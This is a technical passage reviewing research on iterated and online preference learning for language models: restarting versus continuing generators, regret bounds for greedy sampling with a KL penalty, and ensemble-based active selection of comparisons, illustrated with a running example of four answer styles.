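The starting point of the generator mattered too. Wolf and colleagues restarted it from the initial model each round, continued from the last trained generator, or started from a blend of the two. For the blend, they averaged the models' weights:

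new start = (1 − η) × previous start + η × previous trained generator

With η = 1, this is the same as continuing. The researchers applied the KL penalty relative to the new starting point, so a continued generator's reference model also changed each round, and the effects of these changes compound.

Restarting the generator each round was the most robust method. Generators that continued from the previous round carried over any damage from it. They over-optimised in the first two rounds and never recovered, and their average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Restarted generators improved every round even when the researchers trained the reward model on the same equal sample of comparisons, so the difference must have come largely from the generator. Wolf and colleagues attribute it to outputs becoming less varied after long training.

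Blending improved steadily on average, but it didn't rescue the runs that had over-optimised most. It worked much better with the larger reward model, probably because each round damaged the generator less. The researchers think that blending might match or overtake restarting if it ran for more rounds.

Restarting makes the generator lose the useful things it learned along with the harmful ones, and 6,000 steps limit how far it can improve in any round. Continuing could in principle build on earlier progress, but in these experiments the damage outweighed that benefit.

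The generator's failure to recover from a bad first round, even with better reward models later, is the closest this study comes to showing early bias. But over-optimisation caused the lasting harm. Every round used 1,000 instructions, so the results don't show whether a smaller first batch would have done more damage, or whether a good kind of answer had disappeared.

### When retraining stops changing the reward model

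Wolf and colleagues relate their loop to performative prediction, the study of models that influence the data they later predict. A reward model is performatively stable if it has the lowest possible loss on comparisons of the outputs it leads the generator to write, so refitting it to those comparisons would return the same reward model.

A theorem shows that repeated retraining converges quickly to a single stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (it curves upward everywhere, like a bowl) and a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the data. Wolf and colleagues point out that preference training generally breaks the last condition, since a small change in the scores can greatly change what the generator writes.

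Even if the loop did settle, the reward model could still be wrong. In the running example at β = 0.1, where nearly all new comparisons are between two A-style answers, the mistaken reward model's average loss is about 0.69 per comparison, only 0.00001 higher than the true one's. A developer who saw the reward model stop changing, with a loss almost as low as possible, could easily think it was correct.

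### Fresh outputs without fresh comparisons

Some experiments described as online involve no new judgements from raters at all. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a fixed set of comparisons was the starting point for both methods. The offline generator trained directly on those comparisons. The online generator wrote new pairs of answers, and a preference model fitted to the same comparisons picked the winners. (A preference model predicts which of two answers a rater would choose.)

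The online method therefore had no extra information about what raters want, yet it did better. The researchers used four public datasets, generators of 770 million parameters, and a preference model of 11 billion parameters in place of human raters. At the same KL divergence from the initial model, generators trained online generally won more often against a fixed opponent. Their best results were also higher on every dataset, even though the researchers tried many settings for the offline method and only one for the online method. Both methods eventually over-optimised.

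To find out why, Tang and colleagues tested five explanations:

| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Online training covers more varied answers | Train offline on all the pairs from an online run, in shuffled order | Little improvement, except on one dataset |
| The offline answers are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by a strong online generator | Only slightly better than the initial model |
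| The offline generator is worse at telling which answer wins | Compare this ability with the quality of its own answers | Almost no relation between the two |
| The loss function causes the gap | Imitate the winning answers instead | The gap remained on most datasets, but the shuffled online pairs now worked about as well as online training |
| The generators are too small | Use 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap shrank slowly |

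In the first test, Tang and colleagues varied the answers used to train the generator but kept the comparisons behind the preference model the same. This means the result isn't evidence against the kind of coverage that matters in the running example, which is the number of times raters have compared D with other styles. Generating more output and scoring it with the mistaken reward model wouldn't increase that number. The experiment tests how a generator learns from given preferences, so it can't show early bias or its correction.

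As the online generator moved away from the original data, the preference model became less accurate on the new answers, which partly explains the over-optimisation. Thoroughly shuffling the order of the online training pairs made results worse, though slight shuffling did not. This suggests that a generator learns best from answers close to those it currently writes.

Having the initial model write at least one of the two answers was the most useful change to the offline data. Pairs of answers from the initial model and a partly trained one worked better than pairs from two trained models, even when the answers from the trained models differed a lot in quality. Tang and colleagues suggest that pairs that include the initial model resemble the start of online training.

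Another result from Tang and colleagues is a reason for caution about the reweighting formula. They used it in reverse, calculating scores from how much training had changed each answer's probability. Given two of a generator's own answers, these scores picked the better one no more often than chance. The researchers conclude that all their generators were probably far from the theoretical best.

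*LIONs* (2024) found that online training can reduce the amount of data needed. A generator trained on 10,000 offline comparisons, then on 10,000 online samples in one round, did about as well on chat tests as one trained on 100,000 offline comparisons. The paper notes that results may vary with the choice of reward model. These tests measure average quality and don't show which kinds of answer the generator kept.

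More recently, researchers have mostly moved from studying whether to collect feedback repeatedly to studying how. Wolf and colleagues study what to carry over between rounds, and Asghari and colleagues (2026) compare offline, periodic and online collection with simulated raters.

### Changing only the first batch

None of these studies varied only the size of the first batch and measured the variety of the outputs. Ziegler and colleagues came closest, using between 2,500 and 60,000 judgements in total and measuring how much the generator copied. But the total changed along with the number of early judgements, so either could explain a difference between their generators.

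A direct test would give every run the same total number of comparisons and the same number of rounds, but some runs would start with a small batch and receive the rest later. The researchers would count how often each kind of answer appeared after every round, and have new raters compare the kinds that had disappeared with the common ones. They could repeat the test with a few reference-model answers in every later batch to see whether the kinds that had disappeared return.

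Such a test would need many runs, because most small batches are not badly misleading. In the running example, 17.9% of batches of four mislead, compared with about 2% of batches of a hundred. Detecting that difference four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 50 runs for each batch size. Wolf and colleagues used eight runs for most of their methods. Eight runs would contain only one or two misleading batches of four, and an average could hide them.

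The computing time would be manageable with small models. Each four-round run by Wolf and colleagues took about 35 hours on a single graphics processor, plus about 18 hours to score the results with the larger reward model. A hundred runs would take about 5,300 processor-hours.

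## When sampling from the current generator is enough

A mathematical result supports the claim that greedy sampling corrects its own early errors. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that when training includes a KL penalty, the regret of greedy sampling grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. In ordinary bandit problems, which have no such penalty, worst-case regret over T rounds grows at least as fast as √T under any method, and a greedy learner can do much worse because it may permanently abandon the best option.

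### How the algorithm collects comparisons

Each round of the algorithm uses one comparison:

1. For a new prompt, the current generator writes one answer and the reference model writes the other.
2. A rater picks the better answer.
3. The developers refit the reward model to all the comparisons so far.
4. They replace the generator with the exact best generator for the fitted reward, as given by the reweighting formula.

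Step 4 makes the algorithm greedy, but step 1 keeps showing raters whatever the reference model writes, even if the current generator has stopped writing it. In the running example, the reference model uses A and D for a quarter of its answers each, so

chance of an A–D pair = (generator's share of A + generator's share of D) × 25%

D needs 10 such pairs on average to make up A's two-win lead, and dividing 10 by this chance gives the last column.

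| β | Generator's share of A and D together | Chance of an A–D pair | Comparisons until A and D are level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 66.7% | 16.7% | 60 |
| 0.25 | 97.6% | 24.4% | 41 |
| 0.1 | 99.997% | 25.0% | 40 |

When the current generator writes both answers, the same correction takes 440 comparisons at β = 0.25 and 295,000 at β = 0.1. A small β does no harm when the reference model writes one of the two answers. At β = 0.1 the generator nearly always writes A, so about 10 of the 40 comparisons compare A with D, 20 compare it with B or C, and 10 compare two A-style answers.

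A second unlucky result also does little harm. If A wins again and leads by four wins to one, the next A–D pair still comes after about four comparisons, because the reference model samples D as often as before.

### The bounded-ratio lemma

The theorem rests on a limit to how far any candidate generator can move from the reference model. Wu and colleagues write η for 1/β and assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. For every output y,

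exp(−η) ≤ π(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ exp(η)

This follows from the reweighting formula, which multiplies the reference probability by exp(η × r(y))/Z. The numerator lies between 1 and exp(η). Z is the numerator's average over the reference model's outputs, so it lies in the same range, and the ratio stays between exp(−η) and exp(η).

The KL penalty ensures that every candidate generator produces everything the reference model produces, at a rate with a known lower limit. Without it, the best generator would always give one top-scoring output, and two such generators could have no outputs in common.

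### Why the regret grows so slowly

Here, regret in each round is the gap between the best possible penalised reward (expected true reward minus the KL penalty) and the current generator's penalised reward. It is therefore measured against the best generator for that β. In the running example at β = 1, that generator still uses the two worst styles for 21% of its answers, but its regret is zero.

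The first step of the proof bounds the loss in one round by

η × average squared error of the fitted reward

The regret is small because it scales with the square of the error in the fitted reward. Suppose two outputs are equally good and equally common in the reference model, and β = 1. If the fitted reward scores one of them 0.2 higher, the generator produces it 55% of the time and loses 0.005 points. Halving the error to 0.1 cuts the loss to a quarter, 0.00125 points. A learner that always picks the output with the higher score lacks this protection, since a small error can switch all of its choices at once.

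The average in that bound is over the outputs of a hypothetical generator trained on a blend of the fitted and true rewards. Raters never see these outputs, but the lemma shows that the generator's probabilities differ from those of the generators in use by at most a limited factor. Errors measured on real comparisons therefore also limit the errors on the hypothetical generator's outputs.

The proof also uses the reference model's output in each pair. A reward model can be wrong by the same amount on every output for a prompt without affecting the generator, so the proof subtracts the average error over the reference model's outputs. This leaves the difference between the error on one output and the average error on reference outputs, which is the kind of difference that the algorithm's comparisons measure.

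After t comparisons, the squared error is roughly proportional to 1/t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... is about 7.5 after a thousand rounds and 14.4 after a million. If the loss were proportional to the error itself, which shrinks as 1/√t, the totals would be about 62 and 2,000.

The bound's other two factors are the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions and the Eluder dimension, which measures how often a new comparison can involve a difference that earlier comparisons left unresolved.

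Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for offline collection. The number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the best penalised reward grows as 1/ε, compared with the usual 1/ε² without a KL penalty. It also grows in proportion to a coverage coefficient, the largest ratio of how often the reference model would produce a pair to how often the data contain it. If the reference model would produce A–D pairs a hundred times as often as the data contain them, the coefficient would be at least 100.

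### The factor that grows with 1/β

The regret bound also contains the factor exp(η), which can be enormous but doesn't affect the logarithmic rate because it doesn't change with the number of rounds. The detailed proof for the Bradley–Terry model ends with a larger factor, 4η × exp(2η + 1).

The loss in a single round is at most 2 points, one for the reward and one for the penalty, so the bound is informative only once it falls below twice the number of rounds. The last column shows when that happens if all the other factors in the bound equal 1.

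| η | β | exp(η) | Factor in the detailed proof | Rounds before the bound is informative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 80 | 40 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 148 | 1.2 million | 600,000 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 22,026 | 53 billion | 26 billion |

Bai and colleagues trained with β = 0.001. With rewards between 0 and 1, exp(η) would then be a number with 435 digits.

These factors are worst cases. In the running example, the reference model writes each of the four styles a quarter of the time, so no style can become more than four times as common, whatever η is. A factor of 4 could therefore replace exp(η) in the step from the reference model's outputs to the imaginary generator's. The exponential factor matters for good outputs that the reference model writes very rarely, less than about 1 time in 22,000 at η = 10. Wu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the dependence on η is fundamental.

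Their simulations don't settle this, because they use only η = 1, 2 and 3. The generator had six possible outputs, with rewards that depended on known features. At η = 1, greedy sampling had slightly higher total regret than two methods that add a bonus for uncertain outputs, but its regret grew similarly. Each result is an average of five runs.

### When only the top-ranked output counts

Kang proves a stronger-sounding result for a harder way of collecting comparisons, in which the current generator writes both answers and the reference model is used only in the penalty. Total regret stays below a fixed limit no matter how many rounds there are.

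The result uses a more lenient kind of regret. Kang measures only how much worse the fitted reward model's highest-scoring output is than the truly best one. This is called temperature-zero regret, after the setting that makes a language model always choose its most probable word. In the running example, it is 0.41 in every round where A scores above D, and zero once D scores highest. The accuracy of the scores for B and C doesn't matter as long as neither comes first.

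The argument has three steps.

1. Suppose the best output always leads by a clear margin. Then any reward function that ranks a wrong output first must also predict comparisons of the reference model's outputs worse than the true one does, by at least some fixed amount γ₀ of average loss.
2. If scores lie between −B and B, the current generator writes every output at least exp(−2ηB) times as often as the reference model does. It writes every pair at least exp(−4ηB) times as often, so the wrong function's disadvantage on the actual comparisons is at least γ = exp(−4ηB) × γ₀.
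3. That disadvantage builds up with every comparison. The chance that a wrong function still fits best after t comparisons falls at least as fast as exp(−ct), apart from a constant factor, and the sum of these chances over all rounds is finite.

The rate c is γ²/(128 × (log 2 + 2B)²). Because γ contains exp(−4ηB) and the formula squares it, the limit on total regret grows as exp(8ηB). With scores between −1 and 1, that factor is about 3,000 at β = 1 and 5.5 × 10³⁴ at β = 0.1.

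The other constants are large too. On pairs from the reference model, the mistaken reward function in the running example has an average loss 0.089 higher than the true one's, so γ₀ is at most 0.089. The guaranteed upper bound on total regret is then hundreds of millions of points, even at β = 1.

The actual regret is far smaller. If A keeps its lead for 295,000 comparisons at β = 0.1, choosing A instead of D loses about 120,000 points in total. An appendix to Kang's paper also shows that part of the constant comes from the method of proof. For a finite list of candidate preference functions, a different proof gives a limit that grows as exp(2η), which is 485 million at η = 10.

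However, some of the exponential growth is real, because A's lead lasts exponentially longer as β falls. This happens even though the reference model uses D as often as any other style. A total of 120,000 points is bounded, but a developer with a budget of 50,000 comparisons would probably never see the correction.

Kang's offline theorem avoids this problem. When the reference model writes both answers, step 2 is unnecessary and the factor exp(−4ηB) disappears. In the running example, one pair in eight would then be an A–D pair, and A's lead would last 80 comparisons at every β. For finding the best output, the paper's constants are better when comparisons use the reference model's outputs than when they use the current generator's.

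Greedy sampling does much better in the paper's simulation than you would expect from its constants. Kang used the same kind of problem as Wu and colleagues, with six outputs that the reference model produced equally often, and ran it 50 times at each of η = 1, 2 and 3. Temperature-zero regret fell almost to zero well before round 100, even though the current generator wrote both outputs in each comparison. The generators could become quite narrow. The best output led the second best by 1.90 points on average, and at η = 3 a gap that size makes the best output about 300 times as likely as the second best.

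The simulation's design helps explain the fast recovery. All six outputs shared the same 25 adjustable weights, so a comparison between any two also gave information about the other four. In the running example, by contrast, the four styles have separate scores, so a comparison between two A-style answers gives no information about D. A real reward model lies between these extremes, and how quickly it recovers depends on how much the neglected answers have in common with the ones raters still see.

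### The assumptions in practice

**The fixed reference model must already write the good output.** The lemma limits how much training can raise or lower an output's probability. If the reference model writes the best kind of answer once in a million times, the best generator at η = 10 writes it at most 2.2% of the time. Regret measured against that generator can therefore be small even though users rarely get the best kind of answer.

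Collection also slows down. Suppose the reference model used D for only 1% of its answers and A had the same two-win lead. With one answer from each model and a small β, correcting D's score would take about 1,000 comparisons. If the reference model used D for only 0.01% of its answers, it would take about 100,000.

Both theorems also require the reference model to stay the same, so they don't cover systems that use each round's generator as the next reference model. In those systems, the changes compound from round to round.

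Developers can easily include the original model in the comparisons, as Ziegler and colleagues did in their online version.

Both theorems assume **a reward class that contains the truth**, meaning that some setting of the reward model matches the raters' choice probabilities exactly. Suppose instead that the reward model can't distinguish D from B and must give them the same score. Raters prefer A to B 75% of the time and A to D 40% of the time, so if B and D appear equally often, A wins 57.5% of its comparisons against them. The fitted model then scores A 0.30 higher than D, although raters prefer D, and at β = 0.1 the generator uses A about 20 times as often as D. More comparisons would make the estimate of this gap more precise without correcting it.

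The regret bound is also multiplied by the natural logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. Wu and colleagues first assume that this number is finite, though they note that standard techniques extend the result to infinite classes. A reward model with a billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, has up to 2^(16 billion) settings, which gives a logarithm of about 11 billion. This count probably overstates the difficulty, since large networks can learn from far fewer comparisons than they have parameters, but with a factor this large, developers can't use the bound to decide how many comparisons to buy.

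The theory assumes exact optimisation, in which the reward model fits the comparisons as well as possible and the generator then moves directly to the best solution. In practice, training stops early for both models. This can help an underrated style, because a generator that has moved only part of the way towards A still writes some D-style answers.

Other departures from exact optimisation remove the lower limit on an output's probability. Training can eliminate an output that the exact solution would keep, as it did in most runs of GX-Chen and colleagues' test with two equally rewarded answers. Sampling only from the five most probable words, as Asghari and colleagues do, gives some texts a probability of exactly zero. Raters can still see those texts if the reference model writes one answer in each pair without this restriction.

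Fitting the reward model can also break the lower limit, because the best-fitting reward gap between two responses can be infinite when one of them wins every comparison. Both theorems rule this out by assuming bounded rewards, so developers who rely on them have to bound the reward model's scores.

In the theory, the generator also returns to D in the round after the comparisons correct D's score. Retraining from the reference model comes closer to this than continuing to train a narrowed generator, which can recover very slowly.

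Kang assumes that for every prompt, and under every reward function the model could represent, the best output has a higher reward than any other by at least a fixed amount. Wu and colleagues don't need this assumption. Kang defends it by arguing that people can't reliably distinguish outputs whose rewards are nearly equal. But two copies of an answer that differ by one comma would have almost the same reward, so the assumption is more plausible for kinds of answer than for individual texts.

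The condition is also hard to reconcile with a reward model whose weights can change smoothly. Suppose D's fitted score rises gradually from −1.10 to its true value of +0.41. It passes zero, where D ties with A, and the condition forbids ties. A class containing every reward function along this path therefore fails the condition. If a connected class satisfied it, every function in the class would have the same best output, and there would be nothing to learn. So the theorem is useful only for classes with gaps, such as a finite list of candidates.

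Kang acknowledges that the simulation doesn't meet the condition for the whole class, since one possible setting of the weights gives every output the same reward. The true reward function did meet it, because Kang tried random problems until the best output led by at least 0.2 for every prompt, which happened on the 47th problem.

A small margin need not increase the total loss if the reference model generates half the answers. If raters preferred D to A only 51% of the time, then at β = 0.1 A's lead would last about 400 comparisons instead of 40. But each choice of A would lose only 0.04 points instead of 0.41, so the total loss would be about 16 points in both cases.

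### Comparisons that nearly always go the same way

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, object to a different part of the optimistic case. They point out that the guarantees for earlier online methods, with or without deliberate exploration, require a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with the reward range (the gap between the best and worst possible rewards). They argue that this is a weakness of the methods, not just of the proofs.

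The problem comes from the flat ends of the logistic function. A small error in a predicted win probability translates into an error in the reward gap of roughly

error in the gap ≈ error in the win probability / slope of σ at the true gap

At a gap of zero the slope is 0.25, but it shrinks almost exponentially as the gap grows. The table shows how many comparisons of the same pair are needed to measure the gap with a standard error of 0.5.

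| True reward gap | How often the better output wins | Comparisons needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 16 |
| 3 | 95% | 89 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 602 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 88,000 |

Wu and colleagues avoid the steep part of this table by assuming that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no output can beat another more than 73% of the time. D's 82% win rate over B exceeds that limit. The limit is even less realistic for a question with one correct answer, which raters may choose almost every time. Allowing a wider range weakens the guarantee because each comparison can carry less information about the reward gap, and generators can move further from the reference model at the same β. In the running example, the true rewards span 1.50 points, so at β = 0.1 the factor corresponding to exp(η) is about 3.4 million instead of 22,026.

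Chen and colleagues also criticise methods that take the second answer from the reference model. As the generator improves, its answers become much better than the reference model's. The generator's answer then wins nearly every comparison, even if a better answer exists, so the result gives little information about how to improve further.

Suppose the reference model no longer writes A or D, only answers that are 5 points worse than A. A beats those answers 99.3% of the time and D beats them 99.6% of the time. Developers would need about 9,000 comparisons for each style to make the difference between these win rates twice its standard error. Comparing D directly with A would take about 96 comparisons. This difficulty doesn't arise in the original running example because the reference model writes D a quarter of the time, so developers can compare D with A directly.

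Choosing which model supplies the second answer therefore involves a trade-off. The current generator produces answers that are close in quality, which makes each comparison more informative, but it may have stopped producing the underrated style. The reference model still has its original variety, though its answers may be too poor to show which of two good answers is better. One compromise, used in Chen and colleagues' algorithm, is to periodically replace the model that supplies the second answer.

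An exponential guarantee is also only an upper limit, so a method can do much better. Lopsided comparisons do provide less information, but this slows learning only if the decisions that matter depend on them. If raters already prefer one answer 99.995% of the time, a user who wants the better answer doesn't need to know whether the gap is 9 points or 11.

### Where each side is right

Wu and colleagues are right about chance errors like the one in the running example if raters keep seeing the reference model's answers, those answers include the good kind reasonably often, and the reward model can distinguish that kind from the rest. Developers then need no bonus for uncertain outputs, but they need to keep the reference model in the comparisons. A system in which the current generator writes both answers lacks that protection.

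For such a system, the worry is justified when β or the budget is small. The next table gives the limits for an underrated style that wins 60% of its comparisons with A but starts two wins behind. The middle column assumes a small β and one answer from each model. The last column assumes that the current generator writes both answers and that the reference model uses all four styles equally.

| Budget of comparisons | Smallest share of D in the reference model | Smallest β if the current generator writes both answers |
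| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.14 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.11 |

At these limits, correction uses the whole budget on average, so a developer would want a wide margin. A budget 100 times as large makes up for a reference model that writes D 100 times less often, but it only lowers the smallest safe β from 0.21 to 0.11. Kang's theorem holds whether β is above or below the smallest safe value, because a fixed limit on total regret can still be larger than any given budget.

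Chen and colleagues' objection matters later in training, once the generator is much better than the reference model and the remaining choice is between two good kinds of answer. If the reference model writes neither kind, its half of the comparisons can no longer test one directly against the other and so correct the error.

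## Choosing comparisons by the reward model's uncertainty

Raters work much more slowly than the generator, so developers can generate many answers to each prompt and ask a rater to compare only the pair that would improve the reward model most. This practice, called active selection, requires an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty, which a single score for each answer doesn't provide.

### Two meanings of a 50% prediction

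A reward model may predict that each of two answers will win half the time for either of two reasons. Raters may have compared answers like these a thousand times and split evenly. Another comparison would then add almost nothing, because the uncertainty comes from real differences between raters and is called aleatoric. Or nobody may have compared such answers, so the 50% only reflects a lack of data. This is epistemic uncertainty, and a few comparisons could remove much of it.

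To tell the two cases apart, developers train an ensemble of reward models on the same comparisons, starting each from different random weights. If every member predicts 50%, the variance is zero, and a rater's choice can't show that one member is better than another. If half the members predict 90% and the other half 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16. One comparison then gives 0.53 bits of information about which half is right, out of a possible 1 bit.

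### Why the members disagree where data are scarce

Training dozens of full reward models would take too much compute, so the members of an ensemble usually share one large network and differ only in their heads. These are small networks that turn the shared features into a score.

The earlier example of length and correctness shows how random starting weights lead to useful disagreement. Raters in that example had compared only long correct answers with short wrong ones. Training changes the weights on length and correctness by the same amount, so any initial difference between them remains after training.

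| Head | Starting weights (length, correctness) | Trained weights | Long correct beats short wrong | Short correct beats long wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.55, 0.55 | 0, 1.10 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 0.55, 0.55 | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.55, −0.55 | 1.10, 0 | 75% | 25% |

All three heads make the same prediction for the kind of pair that raters have seen. They differ widely on the kind that raters have never seen, which is the comparison that would separate length from correctness. The coverage rule described earlier would choose the same pair, but it needs a fixed list of features. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* belongs to a line of work closer to that rule. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) lists several adaptations of D-optimal design, a statistical method that picks comparisons to make the determinant of the matrix Σ as large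 as possible. (The D stands for determinant and has nothing to do with style D.)

Random starting weights don't reveal chance errors so easily. In the running example, A won three of its four comparisons with D, and only one reward gap fits that result best. If all the heads trained until they fitted the data exactly, they would all predict that D wins 25% of the time, so the ensemble would show no uncertainty about a prediction based on four comparisons.

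An observer who starts by treating every possible win rate between A and D as equally likely, then sees A win three comparisons and lose one, would still give D a 19% chance of being the better style. In a good ensemble, roughly the same share of members should score D above A.

Developers can preserve this doubt by penalising each head for moving away from its starting weights, so that only a lot of evidence moves it far. They can also train each head on a different random resampling of the comparisons. With the four A–D results, D would lead in about 5% of resampled batches and tie with A in another 21%.

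Asghari and colleagues build each member from two networks and add their outputs. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns from the comparisons. Suppose one member's fixed network scores D 1.5 points above A, and another's scores it 1.5 points below. Before any training, the first member predicts that D wins 82% of the time, and the second predicts 18%. After hundreds of comparisons in which D wins 60%, the trainable networks have added about −1.1 and +1.9 to these score differences, and both members predict 60%. After only four comparisons and a few small updates, most of the original difference between their predictions remains.

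### Four ways to pick the pair

An early test of active selection on language models came from Google DeepMind. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, had Gemini Nano, a small language model, write 100 answers to each prompt. They then compared four rules for choosing two of them:

- **Passive sampling** takes two answers at random, as ordinary preference learning does.
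- **Boltzmann sampling** favours answers with high predicted rewards. It picks an answer with probability proportional to exp(r/τ), where a small temperature τ makes the choice almost greedy. It uses a single reward model and no estimate of uncertainty.
- **Infomax** computes every member's predicted choice for every pair, and picks the pair with the largest variance across members.
- **Double Thompson sampling** draws one member of the ensemble at random and takes the answer that this member scores highest. It then draws again until it gets a different answer. After 30 failed attempts, it picks the second answer at random.

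The last rule extends William Thompson's 1933 idea of choosing each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the best. An answer with a low average score still gets compared if some members rank it first.

The rules behave very differently in the running example. Suppose the 100 answers contain 25 in each style, the first 12 comparisons have come in, and the ensemble matches the beliefs of the observer described above. The table gives the chance that each rule picks each kind of pair next, with Boltzmann sampling at a temperature near zero.

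| Rule | A and D | A and either B or C | D and either B or C | B and C | Same style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passive | 13% | 25% | 25% | 13% | 25% |
| Boltzmann | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Infomax | 0% | 0% | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Double Thompson | 17% | 33% | 10% | 5% | 36% |

Boltzmann sampling picks two A-style answers every time, so it repeats the mistake. Infomax avoids A at first because all 12 comparisons so far included A, which leaves the predicted choice between any two other styles with about twice the variance of a choice involving A. Many of the resulting comparisons would help D, but a third of them would only show which of two bad styles is worse.

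Double Thompson sampling begins with only slightly more A–D pairs than passive sampling, but its advantage grows as evidence accumulates. Once raters have shown that B and C are poor, hardly any ensemble member ranks them first, so the rule almost never selects them. If A and D then seem equally likely to be best, about half of all pairs compare A with D.

Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, prove that a related method's regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T, apart from factors that depend on the problem's complexity. They also find that comparing a newer generator's output with an older one's balances exploration and exploitation. Their proof assumes sampling from exact Bayesian beliefs, which an ensemble of heads can only approximate.

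### Results with a fixed generator

Dwaracherla and colleagues used a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro as a simulated rater. When it rated the same pair twice, its answers matched only about 62% of the time. Each batch had 32 comparisons. The ensemble had ten heads, and larger ensembles brought little improvement.

To measure progress, the researchers had Gemini Nano write 100 answers to each new prompt and kept the one the learned reward model scored highest. They then calculated how often the simulated rater would prefer this answer to an ordinary one from Gemini Nano. Double Thompson sampling did best on average over five runs. It needed about a tenth as many comparisons to reach the quality passive sampling reached after 30,000. Infomax did very well in the early batches but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it used comparisons to gather information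 that didn't help identify the best answers, as it does with B and C in the table.

One pair of answers from the experiment resembles A and D. The simulated rater preferred the first answer 57.5% of the time, but under both Boltzmann and double Thompson sampling, the reward model at some point wrongly predicted that the second would win more often. Under Boltzmann sampling, the model never corrected this error. Under double Thompson sampling, the range of plausible predictions for the first answer's chance of winning always extended above 50%, so the method kept collecting relevant evidence, and after 40,000 comparisons the model correctly predicted that the first answer would win more often.

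In this experiment, however, Gemini Nano wrote the candidates throughout and was never retrained, so a mistaken score could not make any kind of answer rarer. The results show that active selection can train a reward model with fewer comparisons, but not whether it still works once the generator has begun to follow the reward model's mistakes.

Dwaracherla and colleagues also tested whether the ensemble's uncertainty estimates were informative. Accuracy on single comparisons can't show this. Suppose one answer beats another 90% of the time. A model that puts its win rate at exactly 50% and a model that gives equal odds to 90% and 10% both predict a 50% chance that it wins a single comparison. But if two raters judge the same pair, the first model predicts a 50% chance that they agree, while the second predicts 82%, which is correct. The researchers therefore scored predictions for groups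 of repeated comparisons. The ensemble did much better than a single reward model on this test, although the two were about equally good at predicting one comparison at a time.

### Results with a generator that keeps learning

Asghari and colleagues later tested active selection with a generator that changed as comparisons arrived. They used a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model and 200,000 training prompts covering writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects. In place of human raters, they used a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human judgements.

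The paper compares four methods: the offline, periodic and online arrangements described at the start, and information-directed exploration, which is online training with infomax selection.

| Method | Answers written for each comparison | Pair that the simulated rater judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline | 2, by the initial generator | Both answers |
| Periodic | 2, by the generator from the previous block | Both answers |
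| Online | 16, by the current generator | Two of the 16 at random |
| Information-directed | 16, by the current generator | The pair whose predicted choice varies most across 100 ensemble members |

The 100 members add well under 5% to the number of parameters. A separate head, which isn't used to calculate the variance, provides the scores that train the generator. Uncertainty therefore affects which answers raters see, but the generator isn't rewarded for writing answers whose scores are uncertain.

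One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water expressed a negative or a positive sentiment. The pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so a rater's choice would show little more than a preference about wording. The pair with the most variance was "positive" and "Neutral", which differ in meaning.

The researchers measured each trained generator's win rate, which is how often the simulated rater preferred its answers to those of the initial generator. Information-directed exploration needed the fewest comparisons to reach a given win rate. It matched offline training on 200,000 comparisons while using fewer than 20,000.

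That figure combines the effects of active selection, continual updates and a change to the training rule. The clearest test of active selection is the comparison with ordinary online training, which also generates 16 answers but picks two at random. The information-directed curve is higher, but the headline figure does not measure that gap. The periodic version is also a weak baseline at this point. Its first block holds 25,600 comparisons, so up to 20,000 it has collected the same kind of data as the offline version.

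### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also project that with a million comparisons, their method would match offline training on a billion. They get this figure by fitting a curve to the results of each method:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of comparisons, and the researchers fit a and b to the measurements. Using this curve means assuming that the win rate keeps rising toward 100% and that the pattern of improvement never changes.

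The experiment measured the tenfold gain, but the thousandfold gain is an untested projection that extends offline training to 5,000 times the experiment's 200,000 comparisons. Using the paper's rounded figures, each tenfold increase in information-directed comparisons would have to match the effect of about a 150-fold increase in offline ones. A small error in either fitted exponent would greatly change the projected gain.

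### The affirmative nudge

Earlier online methods often improved for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse, and going back to an earlier version of the generator avoided its effects, but both gave worse results than the method that Asghari and colleagues settled on. They added a small positive number ε, the affirmative nudge, to the training signal:

signal for answer Y = P(Y preferred to Y′) − 1/2 + ε

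Suppose the reward model gives one answer an 80% chance of beating another. Without the nudge, the signals are +0.3 for the likely winner and −0.3 for the likely loser. A nudge of ε = 0.05 would change them to +0.35 and −0.25, so the generator would learn a little more from raising the probability of good answers than from lowering the probability of bad ones.

The paper reports that the nudge prevents the collapse, but doesn't explain why. Possibly it's because lowering an answer's probability raises the probability of other texts, including nonsense. If the method sampled from the generator's full vocabulary, a constant bonus would cancel out on average, since the generator can't make every answer more likely at once. But the method samples only from the five most probable words at each step, so the nudge should shift probability toward those words. This may keep the text coherent while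 making unusual wording rarer.

The KL penalty in these experiments may also let the generator's outputs narrow, because it keeps the generator close to a moving average of its own recent weights instead of a fixed reference model. Changes can then compound, as they do when each generator becomes the next reference model.

All of this could happen without appearing in the results, because the paper reports win rates and does not measure output diversity. As the running example showed, a generator can lose the best style and still beat its initial version.

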